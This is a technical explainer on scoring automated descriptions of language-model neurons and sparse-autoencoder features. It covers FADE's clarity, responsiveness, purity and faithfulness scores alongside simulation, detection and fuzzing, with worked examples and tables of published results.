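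Low purity does not prove that a feature is polysemantic either. Suppose the description in the worked example were "black cat" and the top five texts were about white cats. If the evaluator gave those texts a 0, responsiveness would still be 0.98 and purity 0.35, but the feature would have a single meaning and the description would be too narrow. The scores alone don't show whether the feature is polysemantic or the description is too narrow, because in both cases the feature fires on texts that the description does not fit. Someone has to read the high-ranking texts that got a 0 and check whether they have something in common with the concept texts.

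A feature whose description has high purity may still have several meanings, because a description that lists all of them can have a purity of 1.

The pattern is also less reliable for neurons, which are rarely silent. If a neuron responds to the described concept but half of the other texts activate it more strongly, the AUC is 0.5 and responsiveness is 0. Purity would also be low, so a correct but incomplete description would look like a wrong one. A neuron can also score high on responsiveness by being less active on the concept than on anything else. If 15 concept texts have the lowest activations in a sample of 500, responsiveness is 1 and purity is about 0.02. These scores would suggest extreme polysemanticity, but the neuron may separate the concept from everything else perfectly.

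When the polysemantic Llama 3.1 neuron mentioned earlier is described as responding to names like "Bryony", the description scores well on clarity and responsiveness but has a purity close to zero. A description of the neuron as responding to the word "is" scores lower on clarity and responsiveness but much higher on purity. Puri and colleagues conclude that the second description is more accurate because it better captures what activates the neuron.

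The purity scores support this less strongly than they seem to. Even a random ranking gets a purity roughly equal to the share of concept texts in the sample, and "is" appears in many sentences, while names like "Bryony" are very rare. Some of the second description's advantage may therefore come from the word's frequency. The first description's low purity does show that the names account for few of the neuron's strongest activations.

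### Concepts missing from the dataset

Both scores need natural texts that show the concept, but preparing a dataset can remove those texts. The preparation of FADE's data removed line breaks. Puri and colleagues also dropped the shortest and longest 5 percent of sentences, along with duplicates and sentences containing only numbers or special characters. They report problems with several new-line features in an SAE with about 65,000 features, and similar problems with features for indentation and for the marker that opens a text.

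These features had wrong descriptions and correctly received low responsiveness scores, which formed a small cluster that did not appear in any other experiment.

But a correct description would have fared no better. Puri and colleagues prepared the evaluation sentences the same way as the explainer's, so the evaluator could not have found a line break in them. Neither score can be calculated without concept texts, and both would be meaningless if the only concept texts were a few sentences mistakenly rated 2. Clarity is better suited to this case because its concept texts are generated.

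More complete data alone would not have produced a good description. Neuronpedia's records for one of the new-line features show that new lines activate it, but the description there is "function definitions in a programming context". Since new lines are common in code, the explainer presumably described the setting instead of the token.

Rare concepts can cause the same difficulty even without preprocessing. A concept that occurs once in a million sentences will appear about five times in FADE's evaluation set, fewer than the 15 concept texts that FADE looks for. Smaller evaluation sets contain too few examples even of much more common concepts. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one set of features for several language models, used the FADE scores on 100 features and 200,000 token positions that were not used to write the descriptions. Twenty of the features were active on fewer than one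 position in a thousand, so each would be expected to fire on fewer than 200 positions. A feature active on one position in 20,000 would fire on about ten.

A feature may also score well on one collection of text and badly on another because its concept is common in only one of them. Van der Ben and colleagues caution that such a difference may arise because the feature is specialised in one domain, not because the score is unreliable. But they also found poor agreement between scores on the Pile and C4. Both are collections of general web text, so specialisation is a much less likely explanation there.

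## Does the description say what the feature makes the model do?

Clarity, responsiveness and purity use only recorded activations, so they can't show whether a description is right about the feature's effects. Faithfulness, the last of the four FADE scores, tests this by changing the feature and looking at what the model writes.

### How faithfulness works

Puri and colleagues draw 50 texts at random from the natural dataset and let the subject model continue each one for 30 tokens. They do this once for each of seven factors applied to the feature: −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. The evaluator then rates how strongly each continuation expresses the described concept, without rating the original text.

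For a neuron, the factor multiplies the neuron's current activation, so a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged. This would not work for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most random texts, because even a factor of 50 would leave its activation at zero. Puri and colleagues therefore multiply the feature's highest activation in the natural dataset. A factor of 10 sets the feature to ten times its observed maximum. This is a much stronger intervention than most neurons get, which may partly explain why neurons score close to zero on this test.

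Let *R*ₖ be the share of continuations that show the concept at factor *k*, and *R*₀ the share when the feature is set to zero. Then

- faithfulness = max(maxₖ *R*ₖ − *R*₀, 0) / (1 − *R*₀).

Suppose 1 of 50 continuations (2 percent) shows the concept at factor zero, and 10 of 50 (20 percent) show it at the best factor. Faithfulness is then (0.20 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18. The score is 1 if some factor puts the concept into every continuation, and 0 if no factor produces the concept more often than factor zero does.

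The denominator is the largest possible gain. Dividing by it barely changes the score for rare concepts but raises it for common ones. If 60 percent of continuations already show the concept and steering raises this to 80 percent, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, although the gain is only ten continuations out of 50.

Discarding partial matches can also change the score. When Boggust and colleagues reimplemented the test, they discarded continuations rated 1 (partial matches), as FADE does for natural texts. Suppose that at one factor the evaluator finds the concept clearly present in five continuations, partly present in 40 and absent in five. *R* is 0.5 if the partial matches are discarded, but 0.1 if they count as failures.

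### What the best factor can hide

The score uses only the factor with the highest share and does not show which factor that was. A neuron that promotes a concept at −50 gets the same score as one that promotes it at 50. SAE feature activations cannot fall below zero, so negative factors produce a state that never occurs in normal use. Because the score is the best of several noisy results, a feature with no effect can also score above zero.

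The available strengths are far apart. A feature might have no visible effect at strength 1 and ruin the text at 10, while the useful strengths in between go untested. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check whether the steered text is still grammatical and meaningful. Broken text can raise or lower the score. If the model repeats "trouble" 30 times, the evaluator may well rate the concept as clearly present, but if it writes a string of unrelated fragments, the evaluator will not find the concept.

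This is a common problem in steering experiments. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, removed outputs with fewer than five tokens, outputs that repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, and outputs to which the unsteered model assigned very low probability. These filters removed about 24 percent of the outputs at layer 20. FADE has no such filter, and some of its factors are extreme.

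The score also misses suppression, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts only increases over *R*₀. If a neuron cuts the share of continuations showing a concept from 60 percent to 5 percent, the drop does not raise its score. The negative factors partly address this, because reversing the sign of a suppressing neuron may make it promote the concept. This works only if the neuron is active enough on the 50 texts for the reversal to have an effect.

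Changing the settings changes the scores a great deal. Boggust and colleagues used ten texts instead of 50 and the factors 0, 1, 10 and 100. Their average faithfulness ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 across three SAEs and three ways of writing descriptions, while Puri and colleagues report averages between 0.10 and 0.29 for SAE features. The two studies also used different layers and descriptions, so the settings may not explain the whole gap. The standard deviations in Boggust and colleagues' study were between 0.40 and 0.46, close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with those averages. Most features must therefore have scored near 0 or 1, with few near the average.

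### Features that never take the test

Steering takes the most computation of any part of FADE, so Puri and colleagues run it only if clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5. This excludes descriptions that are right about a feature's effects but wrong about its inputs. For example, the description "war" would probably fail on clarity for the feature that fires on business competition and moves the output towards war, since texts about wars would not activate the feature much. The description's faithfulness would then never be measured.

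*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in Google's Gemma 2 9B. One SAE feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but no simple description covers the texts that activate it. A language model that used the feature's description to guess which texts would activate the feature scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

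The threshold also makes the published averages hard to interpret, because Puri and colleagues do not say how they treat untested features. Suppose 600 of 1,000 features pass and have an average faithfulness of 0.30. The reported average is 0.30 if the other 400 are left out and 0.18 if they count as zeros. Counting them as zeros favors methods with clear descriptions, because more of their features get tested. Leaving them out means each method's average covers a different set of features.

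The results do not settle which rule applies. In a comparison of SAE sizes, the descriptions by Puri and colleagues and those from Neuronpedia both average 0.17 for faithfulness on the SAE with about 16,000 features. In a comparison of description methods, both average 0.21, although each set's clarity, responsiveness and purity scores are the same in the two comparisons.

A switch from one rule to the other could explain the change only if about four fifths of the features passed the threshold under both sets of descriptions (0.17 / 0.21 ≈ 0.81). Neuronpedia's average clarity is 0.43, so four fifths of its descriptions could reach 0.5 only if nearly all of those scored barely above it and nearly all the rest scored close to zero. The change remains unexplained, which is a good reason not to read much into a difference of 0.04 between two faithfulness averages.

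### Earlier ways of testing effects

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons already included a causal test, called ablation scoring. GPT-4 reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The researchers then run GPT-2 with these predictions in place of the real activations and measure how much its next-token probabilities change (*D*ₚ). For comparison, they replace the real activations with the neuron's average and measure the change again (*D*ₐ). The score is

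- ablation score = 1 − *D*ₚ / *D*ₐ.

A score of 1 means GPT-2 behaves exactly as it did with the real neuron, and 0 means the predictions were no better than a constant. Even when the predicted activations had a correlation of 0.9 with the real ones, the average ablation score was only about 0.6 on a mix of strongly activating and random texts, and about 0.3 on random texts alone. Predictions that closely match a neuron's activations can thus miss much of its effect on the model. OpenAI still used the correlation for most of its results because it was much simpler to compute.

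Ablation scoring doesn't check whether the description names the effect. If a neuron fires on full stops and makes the model capitalise the next word, the description "full stops" could get a perfect ablation score without mentioning capital letters.

Huang and colleagues test the effect more directly by giving a neuron the activation it has on a different input. Unlike scaling by a factor of 50, this uses only values that the neuron takes in normal operation. The results were weak even for the descriptions that GPT-4 had scored highest, but they don't prove that the neurons play no part. Many neurons may carry the same information, so changing one might not change the answer.

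Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring, which differs from faithfulness in three ways. It starts from texts on which the feature naturally fires, cut off at the first token that activates it, so the steering begins where the feature would have become active anyway. It uses the same strength of intervention for all features. And it does not ask for a rating. A language model reads up to eight tokens of new text and then assigns a probability to the description as the thing the passage contains an amplified amount of. The score is the average gain in log probability from steering:

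- *S* = E[log *p*(description | steered text)] − E[log *p*(description | normal text)].

If the probability of the description is 0.02 after a steered text and 0.005 after the normal one, that pair contributes log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Paulo and colleagues fix the steering strength because any feature becomes easy to describe if steering is strong enough to make the model write the same thing every time. They measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. For each feature, they adjust the steering until the divergence is within 10 percent of a target. In FADE, the same steering factor can barely affect the model's output for one feature and overwhelm it for another, so the score partly reflects how strong the steering was.

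At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had higher intervention scores than random directions, especially under stronger steering. The descriptions also scored higher than the same descriptions shuffled among features. Many features that scored poorly in tests based on activating texts had effects that were easy to describe.

### The output test as a multiple-choice question

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a test that avoids absolute ratings. The subject model generates three sets of text by continuing open-ended prompts such as "I think", one with the described feature amplified and two with a random feature amplified instead. The researchers set the amplification strength by KL divergence, as in intervention scoring. A judge model gets the three sets in random order and picks the one that best matches the description. The description passes if the judge picks the right set, so guessing succeeds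 a third of the time. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this test to SAEs for three models in *SAEExplainer*.

This test can detect a slight effect that faithfulness would miss, because the concept need not be clearly present. Broad descriptions also pass more easily. For example, "computer code" would pass for a feature that promotes one particular programming language, as long as neither random feature promotes code.

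He et al. tested 300 features in each of six layers, using five methods of producing descriptions. In five of the layers, 57 to 77 percent passed. In the sixth, layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, 33 to 40 percent passed, hardly better than guessing.

These rates are much higher than FADE's averages, but they include some correct guesses. Neuronpedia's default descriptions passed for 63 percent of features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the judge either recognised the right set or guessed at random among all three, it recognised the right set for about 44 percent of features, since 0.44 + 0.56 / 3 ≈ 0.63.

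The study also measures how well descriptions chosen by activation capture a feature's effect on output. Its explainer receives the feature's vector and proposes several descriptions. Another model writes texts from each one, and the researchers train the explainer to prefer the descriptions whose texts activate the feature most. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer's descriptions passed the output test for 76 percent of features, compared with 69 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 to 12.7 percentage points. Describing a feature's inputs better therefore seems to help somewhat in describing its outputs.

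When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to six and then ten, a larger share of the texts written from the chosen descriptions activated the feature, but the output score fell each time. They suggest that picking the description with the strongest activation from a larger pool favours narrow descriptions built around trigger words over those that capture the feature's broader meaning.

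### Why lists of promoted tokens score highest

Puri and colleagues compared their descriptions with Neuronpedia's and with two simple baselines. One baseline, TF-IDF, picks words that are frequent in the feature's 15 most strongly activating texts but uncommon elsewhere. The other lists ten tokens that the feature promotes, without using the activating texts.

| Description | Faithfulness | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
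|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted tokens | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Puri and colleagues' own | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

To find the promoted tokens, they multiply the feature's decoder vector *d* by the unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ. The SAE adds *d* to the model's internal state when the feature is active, and the model uses *W*ᵤ at its last step to turn the internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The product *W*ᵤ*d* estimates how much the feature raises each token's score, and the ten tokens with the highest estimates become the description.

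The high faithfulness is therefore not surprising. Steering adds a multiple of *d* to the internal state, the list contains the tokens that *d* pushes up most, and the evaluator checks whether the text is about those words. The estimate leaves out what later layers do to *d*, but few layers remain to change the result, because these features come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, more than three quarters of the way through the model.

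The list doesn't describe which inputs activate the feature, so it has the lowest clarity of the four. For the "trouble" feature, the list includes "difficulties", "problems" and "mischief". An evaluator could write many texts about difficulties and mischief without using "into trouble", the expression that activates the feature most strongly.

For other features, the inputs and outputs are similar. One feature fires on random strings of letters, and its promoted tokens include "fd", "wer" and "sdf". This overlap may be common, since the token lists score about as well as Neuronpedia's descriptions on responsiveness and purity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions combining both kinds of evidence were more accurate than those based on either alone.

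The advantage of 0.08 is twice the unexplained change between the two comparisons, and it appears within a single comparison. But the clarity threshold of 0.5 makes it harder to interpret. The token lists have an average clarity of 0.38, so at most 76 percent of them can have reached the threshold. If untested features count as zeros, the tested lists must average at least 0.38 on faithfulness, and the advantage on tested features may be larger than the table suggests. If untested features are left out, the 0.29 covers only features whose promoted tokens also activate them, and these may be unusually easy to steer towards their description.

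### A wrong description or a weak feature

A low faithfulness score may mean that the description is wrong about the feature's effects. It may also mean that steering the feature has little detectable effect, in which case no description would score well.

The token lists raised average faithfulness on the same SAE from 0.21 to 0.29, so some of the low scores seem to come from descriptions that name the wrong effect. But 0.29 is still low for descriptions taken directly from each feature's estimated effect, which suggests that many features have little effect when FADE steers them.

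Results from late layers support the first reading. In Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues found that their descriptions still had an input score above 80 percent at 90 percent of the model's depth, but their output score there was the lowest of the five depths tested. Paulo and colleagues, however, found higher intervention scores in later layers of the same model. They had shown their explainer which tokens became more likely under steering, whereas He and colleagues trained theirs to find texts that activate the feature. Late features thus appear to have effects that a short phrase can capture, if the explainer is given information about those effects. The two studies used different tests and SAEs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

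The most direct evidence for the second reading comes from Khan and colleagues, who measured how strongly they had to steer a feature to change how often the model refused requests. They selected 300 features per SAE that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's next-token probabilities. This left 75 of the 300 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and all 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then steered each remaining feature at strengths up to 20 and looked for the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points.

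| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Features steered | Features that never reached the ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 75 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 100 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 | 0% |

The features that missed the target may still affect refusals. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, steering them in the opposite direction at strength 20 lowered refusals substantially, which suggests that they needed stronger positive steering than the experiment allowed. The automatic refusal detector also caught only 57.5 percent of refusals in a check of 160 outputs, so some features may have reached the target unnoticed. A test with a few fixed strengths, like FADE's, can likewise make a feature that is hard to steer appear to have no effect.

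The effect of steering a feature can also come partly from similar features. If two features' decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of *c*, adding α times the first vector also moves the model's activations by about α*c* in the direction of the second. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours usually needed less steering. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of other features were. A high faithfulness score may therefore partly measure the effect of a group of similar features. This experiment covered only refusals, and it isn't known how far the pattern extends to other concepts.

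A low score would be easier to interpret alongside the KL divergence that steering caused and the faithfulness of the token list for the same feature on the same continuations. If the divergence is close to zero at every steering factor, the steering was too weak or the feature does little. If the divergence is large and the token list scores well, the original description is probably wrong about the effect. If the divergence is large and both descriptions score badly, someone should read the continuations. Steering may have made the text incoherent, or the feature may change something that a judge looking for a topic would overlook, such as capital letters after a full stop.

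## How do the four scores differ from simulation, detection and fuzzing?

Before FADE, most pipelines judged a description by simulation, detection or fuzzing. All three measure how well an evaluator can use the description to predict where the feature fires on existing text. They differ in what the evaluator predicts and which texts it sees.

### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in its 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons. The evaluator reads the description and a text, then predicts the feature's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average of the eleven possible numbers, weighted by the probability the evaluator gives to each (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If the evaluator gives "0" a probability of 0.7 and "10" a probability of 0.3, the prediction is 3.

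The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions *s* and the real activations *a* over all tokens *i* in the test texts, where *s̄* and *ā* are the averages:

- simulation score = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² · Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²).

The score stays the same if every prediction *s* becomes α*s* + β, with α positive. Subtracting the average removes β, and α cancels because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to predict whether a neuron's activation peaks at 0.3 or at 30. Ablation scoring does depend on scale, because it puts the predictions into the model in place of the real activations.

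Unlike clarity, the correlation depends on the gaps between activations. If the predictions are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10 and the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 8, the score is 1. If the last activation were 800, the score would fall to 0.88, although the activations would be in the same order.

The choice of texts matters at least as much as the formula. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons fire so rarely that a random sample contains few useful examples. The usual solution is to mix the texts that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones. Choi and colleagues use the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in a held-out collection and five random excerpts.

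This mixture lets descriptions that are too broad score well. If predictions and activations are all-or-nothing and firing tokens are rare, the correlation is roughly √(description precision × description recall), counted over tokens. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose each of the 20 strongest excerpts contains one such "stop", and the five random excerpts contain a single "stop" in some other context. The description "the word 'stop'" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 20/21, so it scores about 0.98. A description that covers only "stop" after "don't", and misses half the cases, scores about 0.71. If ordinary text had ten other uses of "stop" for each one that activates the feature, the broad description would score only about 0.30 there.

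Choi and colleagues include the random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, but five excerpts contain at most about 325 tokens, excluding a standard chat header. A broad description can therefore still get a high simulation score, which is consistent with the precision of 0.64 that Huang and colleagues measured for OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions.

Puri and colleagues write that simulation favours broad, high-level descriptions. A description that is too broad, such as "the word 'stop'", can still score well, but only if it picks out the right tokens in the strongest texts. Vague descriptions score poorly. Among five candidates that Choi and colleagues show for one Llama neuron, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, a description about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one about technical or context-specific words scored 0.04.

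The score also depends on the evaluator's skill. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions, the average was 0.61 with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for simulation and 0.38 with a 70-billion-parameter model that had only been given instructions.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues consider it more important to predict whether an SAE feature activates than how strongly, because SAE features are inactive on almost all text. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, proposes detection and fuzzing, which EleutherAI first described in a July 2024 blog post.

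In detection, the evaluator receives the description and five texts at a time, and says for each text whether the feature fires on it. The blog post used 50 texts on which the feature fires, spread evenly over its activation range, and 20 random texts on which it is silent. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each. The score is the balanced accuracy:

- detection score = ½ · (share of firing texts accepted + share of silent texts rejected).

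The first share is description recall. Because the firing texts cover the whole activation range, a description has to account for weak activations as well as strong ones. For example, one SAE feature fires on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". A description of the general concept of a buffer, written from the strongest texts, scored 0.74, and one that included the other words scored 0.93.

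The second share can differ greatly from description precision. Suppose the evaluator accepts 60 percent of the texts on which the feature fires and 5 percent of those on which it doesn't, which gives a detection score of about 0.78. If the feature fires on 1,000 texts in a million, the evaluator would accept 600 of those and about 50,000 others, so the feature would fire on only about 1 percent of the texts that fit the description.

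Detection and responsiveness use similar judgements but group the texts differently. Detection groups texts by whether the feature fires and checks the evaluator's answers, while responsiveness groups them by the evaluator's ratings and compares the activations. Suppose that, out of 100 firing and 100 silent texts, the evaluator accepts 65. The feature fires on 92 percent of those and is silent on 70 percent of the other 135, so the detection score is 0.78. If the feature always fires with the same strength, the AUC is 0.81 and responsiveness is 0.63. The two scores differ partly because chance is 0.5 for detection and 0 for responsiveness.

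Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The evaluator sees texts with some tokens marked and says whether every marked token fits the description. The score is again balanced accuracy, but there are two ways to produce the wrongly marked texts. EleutherAI's blog post used 70 texts on which the feature fires, marking the activating tokens in 50 of them and random other tokens in the other 20. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page defines a version that marks random tokens in texts on which the feature does not fire, so the evaluator may be able to reject a text for its subject without considering the marks.

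The first version can be too hard. When EleutherAI inspected individual features, the evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, failed badly on the wrongly marked texts.

A description can score well on fuzzing by naming the right tokens, even if it omits the context in which the feature fires on them. Take a feature that fires on "is" only in certain sentences. The description "the word 'is'" would score well on fuzzing, because "is" is the marked token in every correctly marked text. It would score worse on detection, because many of the texts where the feature doesn't fire also contain "is". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

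Fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is. Across 600 SAE features, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so simulating it mostly means finding the few tokens that activate it, and fuzzing tests the same ability.

### Cost

EleutherAI measured how many tokens a language model reads and writes to score a description on five texts. Simulation took about 24,000 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, while detection or fuzzing took about 780 of input and 12 of output. At July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, scoring a million features would cost $4,700 with simulation and $125 with detection or fuzzing. A full detection test on 70 texts would need 14 such requests per feature, which would cost about $1,750 per million features.

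Puri and colleagues estimate that using the same model to generate and rate FADE's texts costs $0.0042 per feature, or $4,200 per million features. Running the subject model on the generated texts cost them another $0.024 per feature, with a setup they describe as suboptimal.

But simulation can be cheap. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned evaluator predicts activations directly, without worked examples. They spent $5,174 on simulation for 458,752 neurons, with 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. This is about $230 per million descriptions, each tested on 25 excerpts.

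### The seven scores side by side

| Score | Texts | What is judged | Activations or effects | Faults it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Natural, mostly the strongest | Every token | Activations | Wrong tokens; too narrow for the strongest texts |
| Detection | Natural, from the whole activation range | Whole texts | Activations | Too narrow; too broad if the extra cases are common |
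| Fuzzing | Natural, with marked tokens | Marked tokens | Activations | Wrong tokens |
| Clarity | Generated from the description, compared with natural | Whole texts | Activations | Too broad; missing context |
| Responsiveness | Natural, with extra strong ones | Whole texts | Activations | Unrelated to the feature |
| Purity | Natural, with extra strong ones | Whole texts | Activations | Too narrow; covers one of several meanings |
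| Faithfulness | Generated by the steered subject model | Whole continuations | Effects | Wrong about the effect |

FADE adds a test of generated text and a test of effects, but it has no score for individual tokens. Only simulation and fuzzing would expose a description that identifies the right sentences but the wrong word in them.

Boggust and colleagues instead group detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity together as tests of whether a description matches known activating texts. Slightly broad descriptions do well on all four of these tests.

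### Transluce's descriptions under FADE

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every neuron in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first generated 50 candidate descriptions for each neuron in a sample and fine-tuned the explainer on those with the highest simulation scores. They then used this explainer to write 25 new candidates for every neuron and again kept the best by simulation score.

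Puri and colleagues tested these descriptions with FADE on 1,000 random neurons in layer 19. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10 percent with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and their purity was worse. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to Transluce's reliance on the simulation score, which they say matches clarity more closely and gives too little weight to responsiveness and purity.

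The result for the top 10 percent is the better evidence, because it doesn't involve Puri and colleagues' own descriptions. But every description in the sample had already scored higher than 24 others on simulation. The relationship could be weak among these descriptions and still be strong among all the candidates, just as height may predict little about ability among professional basketball players.

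The comparison between the two sets of descriptions has other problems. Puri and colleagues had tuned their prompts using the same FADE scores that they used for the comparison, though they seem to have done the tuning on layer 20 of Gemma 2 rather than on the Llama neurons. They also wrote their descriptions from Pile sentences prepared in the same way as the test sentences, whereas Transluce used chat conversations and web pages. They acknowledge that the data may explain part of the difference in scores. They report no simulation scores for their own descriptions, so we don't know whether Transluce's would score higher on that test.

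Another problem is that these neurons can also have strongly negative activations, and Transluce wrote a separate description for each direction. One neuron, for example, has strongly positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative ones on texts about the Pacific Northwest. FADE ranks texts by absolute activation, so texts from both directions can appear at the top, and an accurate description of one direction can get a low purity score because of texts from the other. Puri and colleagues do not say which description they tested.

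Scoring the rejected descriptions would test the paper's explanation more directly. If choosing by simulation score harms purity, the description chosen for each neuron should have lower purity than the average of the 24 rejected ones, with the data and the explainer held constant.

### Neuron 5183

Puri and colleagues' main example is the polysemantic Llama neuron from earlier sections, number 5183 in layer 19. Transluce's description, which lists names such as "Bryson" and "Bryony", had near-zero purity but a simulation score of 0.77, so the predictions accounted for about 59 percent (0.77²) of the variation in activation on the test excerpts. Puri and colleagues' own description, "Presence and significance of the word 'is'", was purer.

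Both results make sense if the neuron's strongest texts differ from the ones just below them. Transluce gave its explainer 10 to 20 of the strongest texts, and the simulation test also used mostly the strongest texts. Puri and colleagues drew theirs at random from the top 1,000, and their sample included names such as "Bernstein" and "Brittney" alongside the neuron's other meanings. Names may dominate the top 20 while "is" accounts for much of the rest.

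The example therefore supports the claim that a high simulation score can hide polysemanticity. It is weaker evidence that optimising for the score caused the poor description, because an explainer given only the most strongly activating texts might have described the names anyway. Choi and colleagues list this reliance on the strongest texts as a limitation and say their pipeline could easily be changed to use weaker ones. Simulation on texts from the whole activation range might have revealed the missing meanings with the same formula.

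### Do the scores rank methods alike?

In October 2025, Boggust and colleagues evaluated the same descriptions with detection, fuzzing and all four FADE scores. They compared their semantic regexes with two kinds of natural-language description, using 100 features per layer from three SAEs. The table lists the SAEs on which they found statistically significant evidence that semantic regexes were better than the shorter natural-language descriptions, or no more than 5 percent worse than natural language.

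| Score | Better than the shorter descriptions | No more than 5 percent worse than natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | All three | All three |
| Detection | GPT-2, Gemma 65k | GPT-2 |
| Fuzzing | GPT-2, Gemma 65k | – |
| Responsiveness | GPT-2, Gemma 65k | Gemma 65k |
| Purity | – | – |
| Faithfulness | – | – |

For the shorter descriptions, detection, fuzzing and responsiveness gave similar results. Semantic regexes were better on the same two SAEs and had no significant advantage on the third, a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 features. Clarity also showed an advantage there. The results differed more on the 5 percent criterion, which detection and responsiveness each met on a different SAE. A dash means only that the evidence was insufficient, not that the methods were equal or that semantic regexes were worse.

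In this study, responsiveness results were closer to detection and fuzzing results than to the other FADE scores. This is unsurprising, since responsiveness and detection both rely on an evaluator judging whether a description fits natural texts. A team that already uses detection would probably learn more from adding clarity or faithfulness than from adding responsiveness.

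## What have the four scores shown about features and ways of describing them?

A FADE score measures how well a description fits a feature, so a low average can result from the descriptions or the features. If two sets of descriptions cover the same features, the set with the higher average is better. Comparisons between kinds of feature are harder to interpret, because a method of writing descriptions may work better for one kind than another.

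In February 2025, Puri and colleagues compared both features and ways of describing them. For each condition, they scored 1,000 random features from one layer, usually layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Their usual evaluator was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which also seems to have been their usual explainer.

### How large a difference has to be

Puri and colleagues warn that their results vary widely, because some features are harder to describe and some descriptions are worse than others. Averages over 1,000 features can still be useful, but with such a wide spread, small differences between them are weak evidence.

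They print no standard deviations. Boggust and colleagues, who scored SAE features from the same model, found standard deviations of about 0.4 for clarity and 0.25 for responsiveness and purity. With that much variation and a fresh sample of 1,000 features per condition, the 95 percent margin for the difference between two clarity averages is

- 1.96 · √(2 · 0.4² / 1,000) ≈ 0.035,

and about 0.02 for responsiveness and purity. If Puri and colleagues scored the same features in every condition, smaller differences could also be real. These margins cover only the choice of features. Repeating the whole pipeline adds variation of its own, which van der Ben and colleagues studied using FADE's purity score among others.

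### Neurons, SAE features and larger SAEs

| Features in layer 20 | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16–0.17 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The differences between neurons and the smaller SAE all exceed the margins. SAE features have higher purity, as one would expect if they are less polysemantic. Their higher faithfulness is harder to interpret, because FADE steers most neurons much less strongly than SAE features.

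Puri and colleagues attribute the lower clarity of SAE features to their narrowness. A feature that responds to one word in one kind of context needs a more exact description than a short phrase usually gives. But chance and differences in style and length can also raise clarity scores, more so for neurons than for SAE features, which may explain some of the 0.10 gap.

The comparison of the two SAEs mostly avoids that problem, and it shows a similar drop. Features in the larger SAE do seem narrower. On average, 71 features are active on each token in the smaller SAE and 114 in the larger, so a typical feature fires on about 0.43 percent of tokens in the smaller and 0.17 percent in the larger.

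For example, suppose a small SAE has one feature for the word "make", and a larger SAE has four, each for "make" in a different kind of phrase. The description "the word 'make'" gets a clarity close to 1 for the single feature. If ordinary sentences rarely activate the features and the evaluator's texts divide evenly among the four kinds of phrase, the same description gets only about 0.25 for each of the four features.

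Boggust and colleagues found the same drop with features from every layer of the model.

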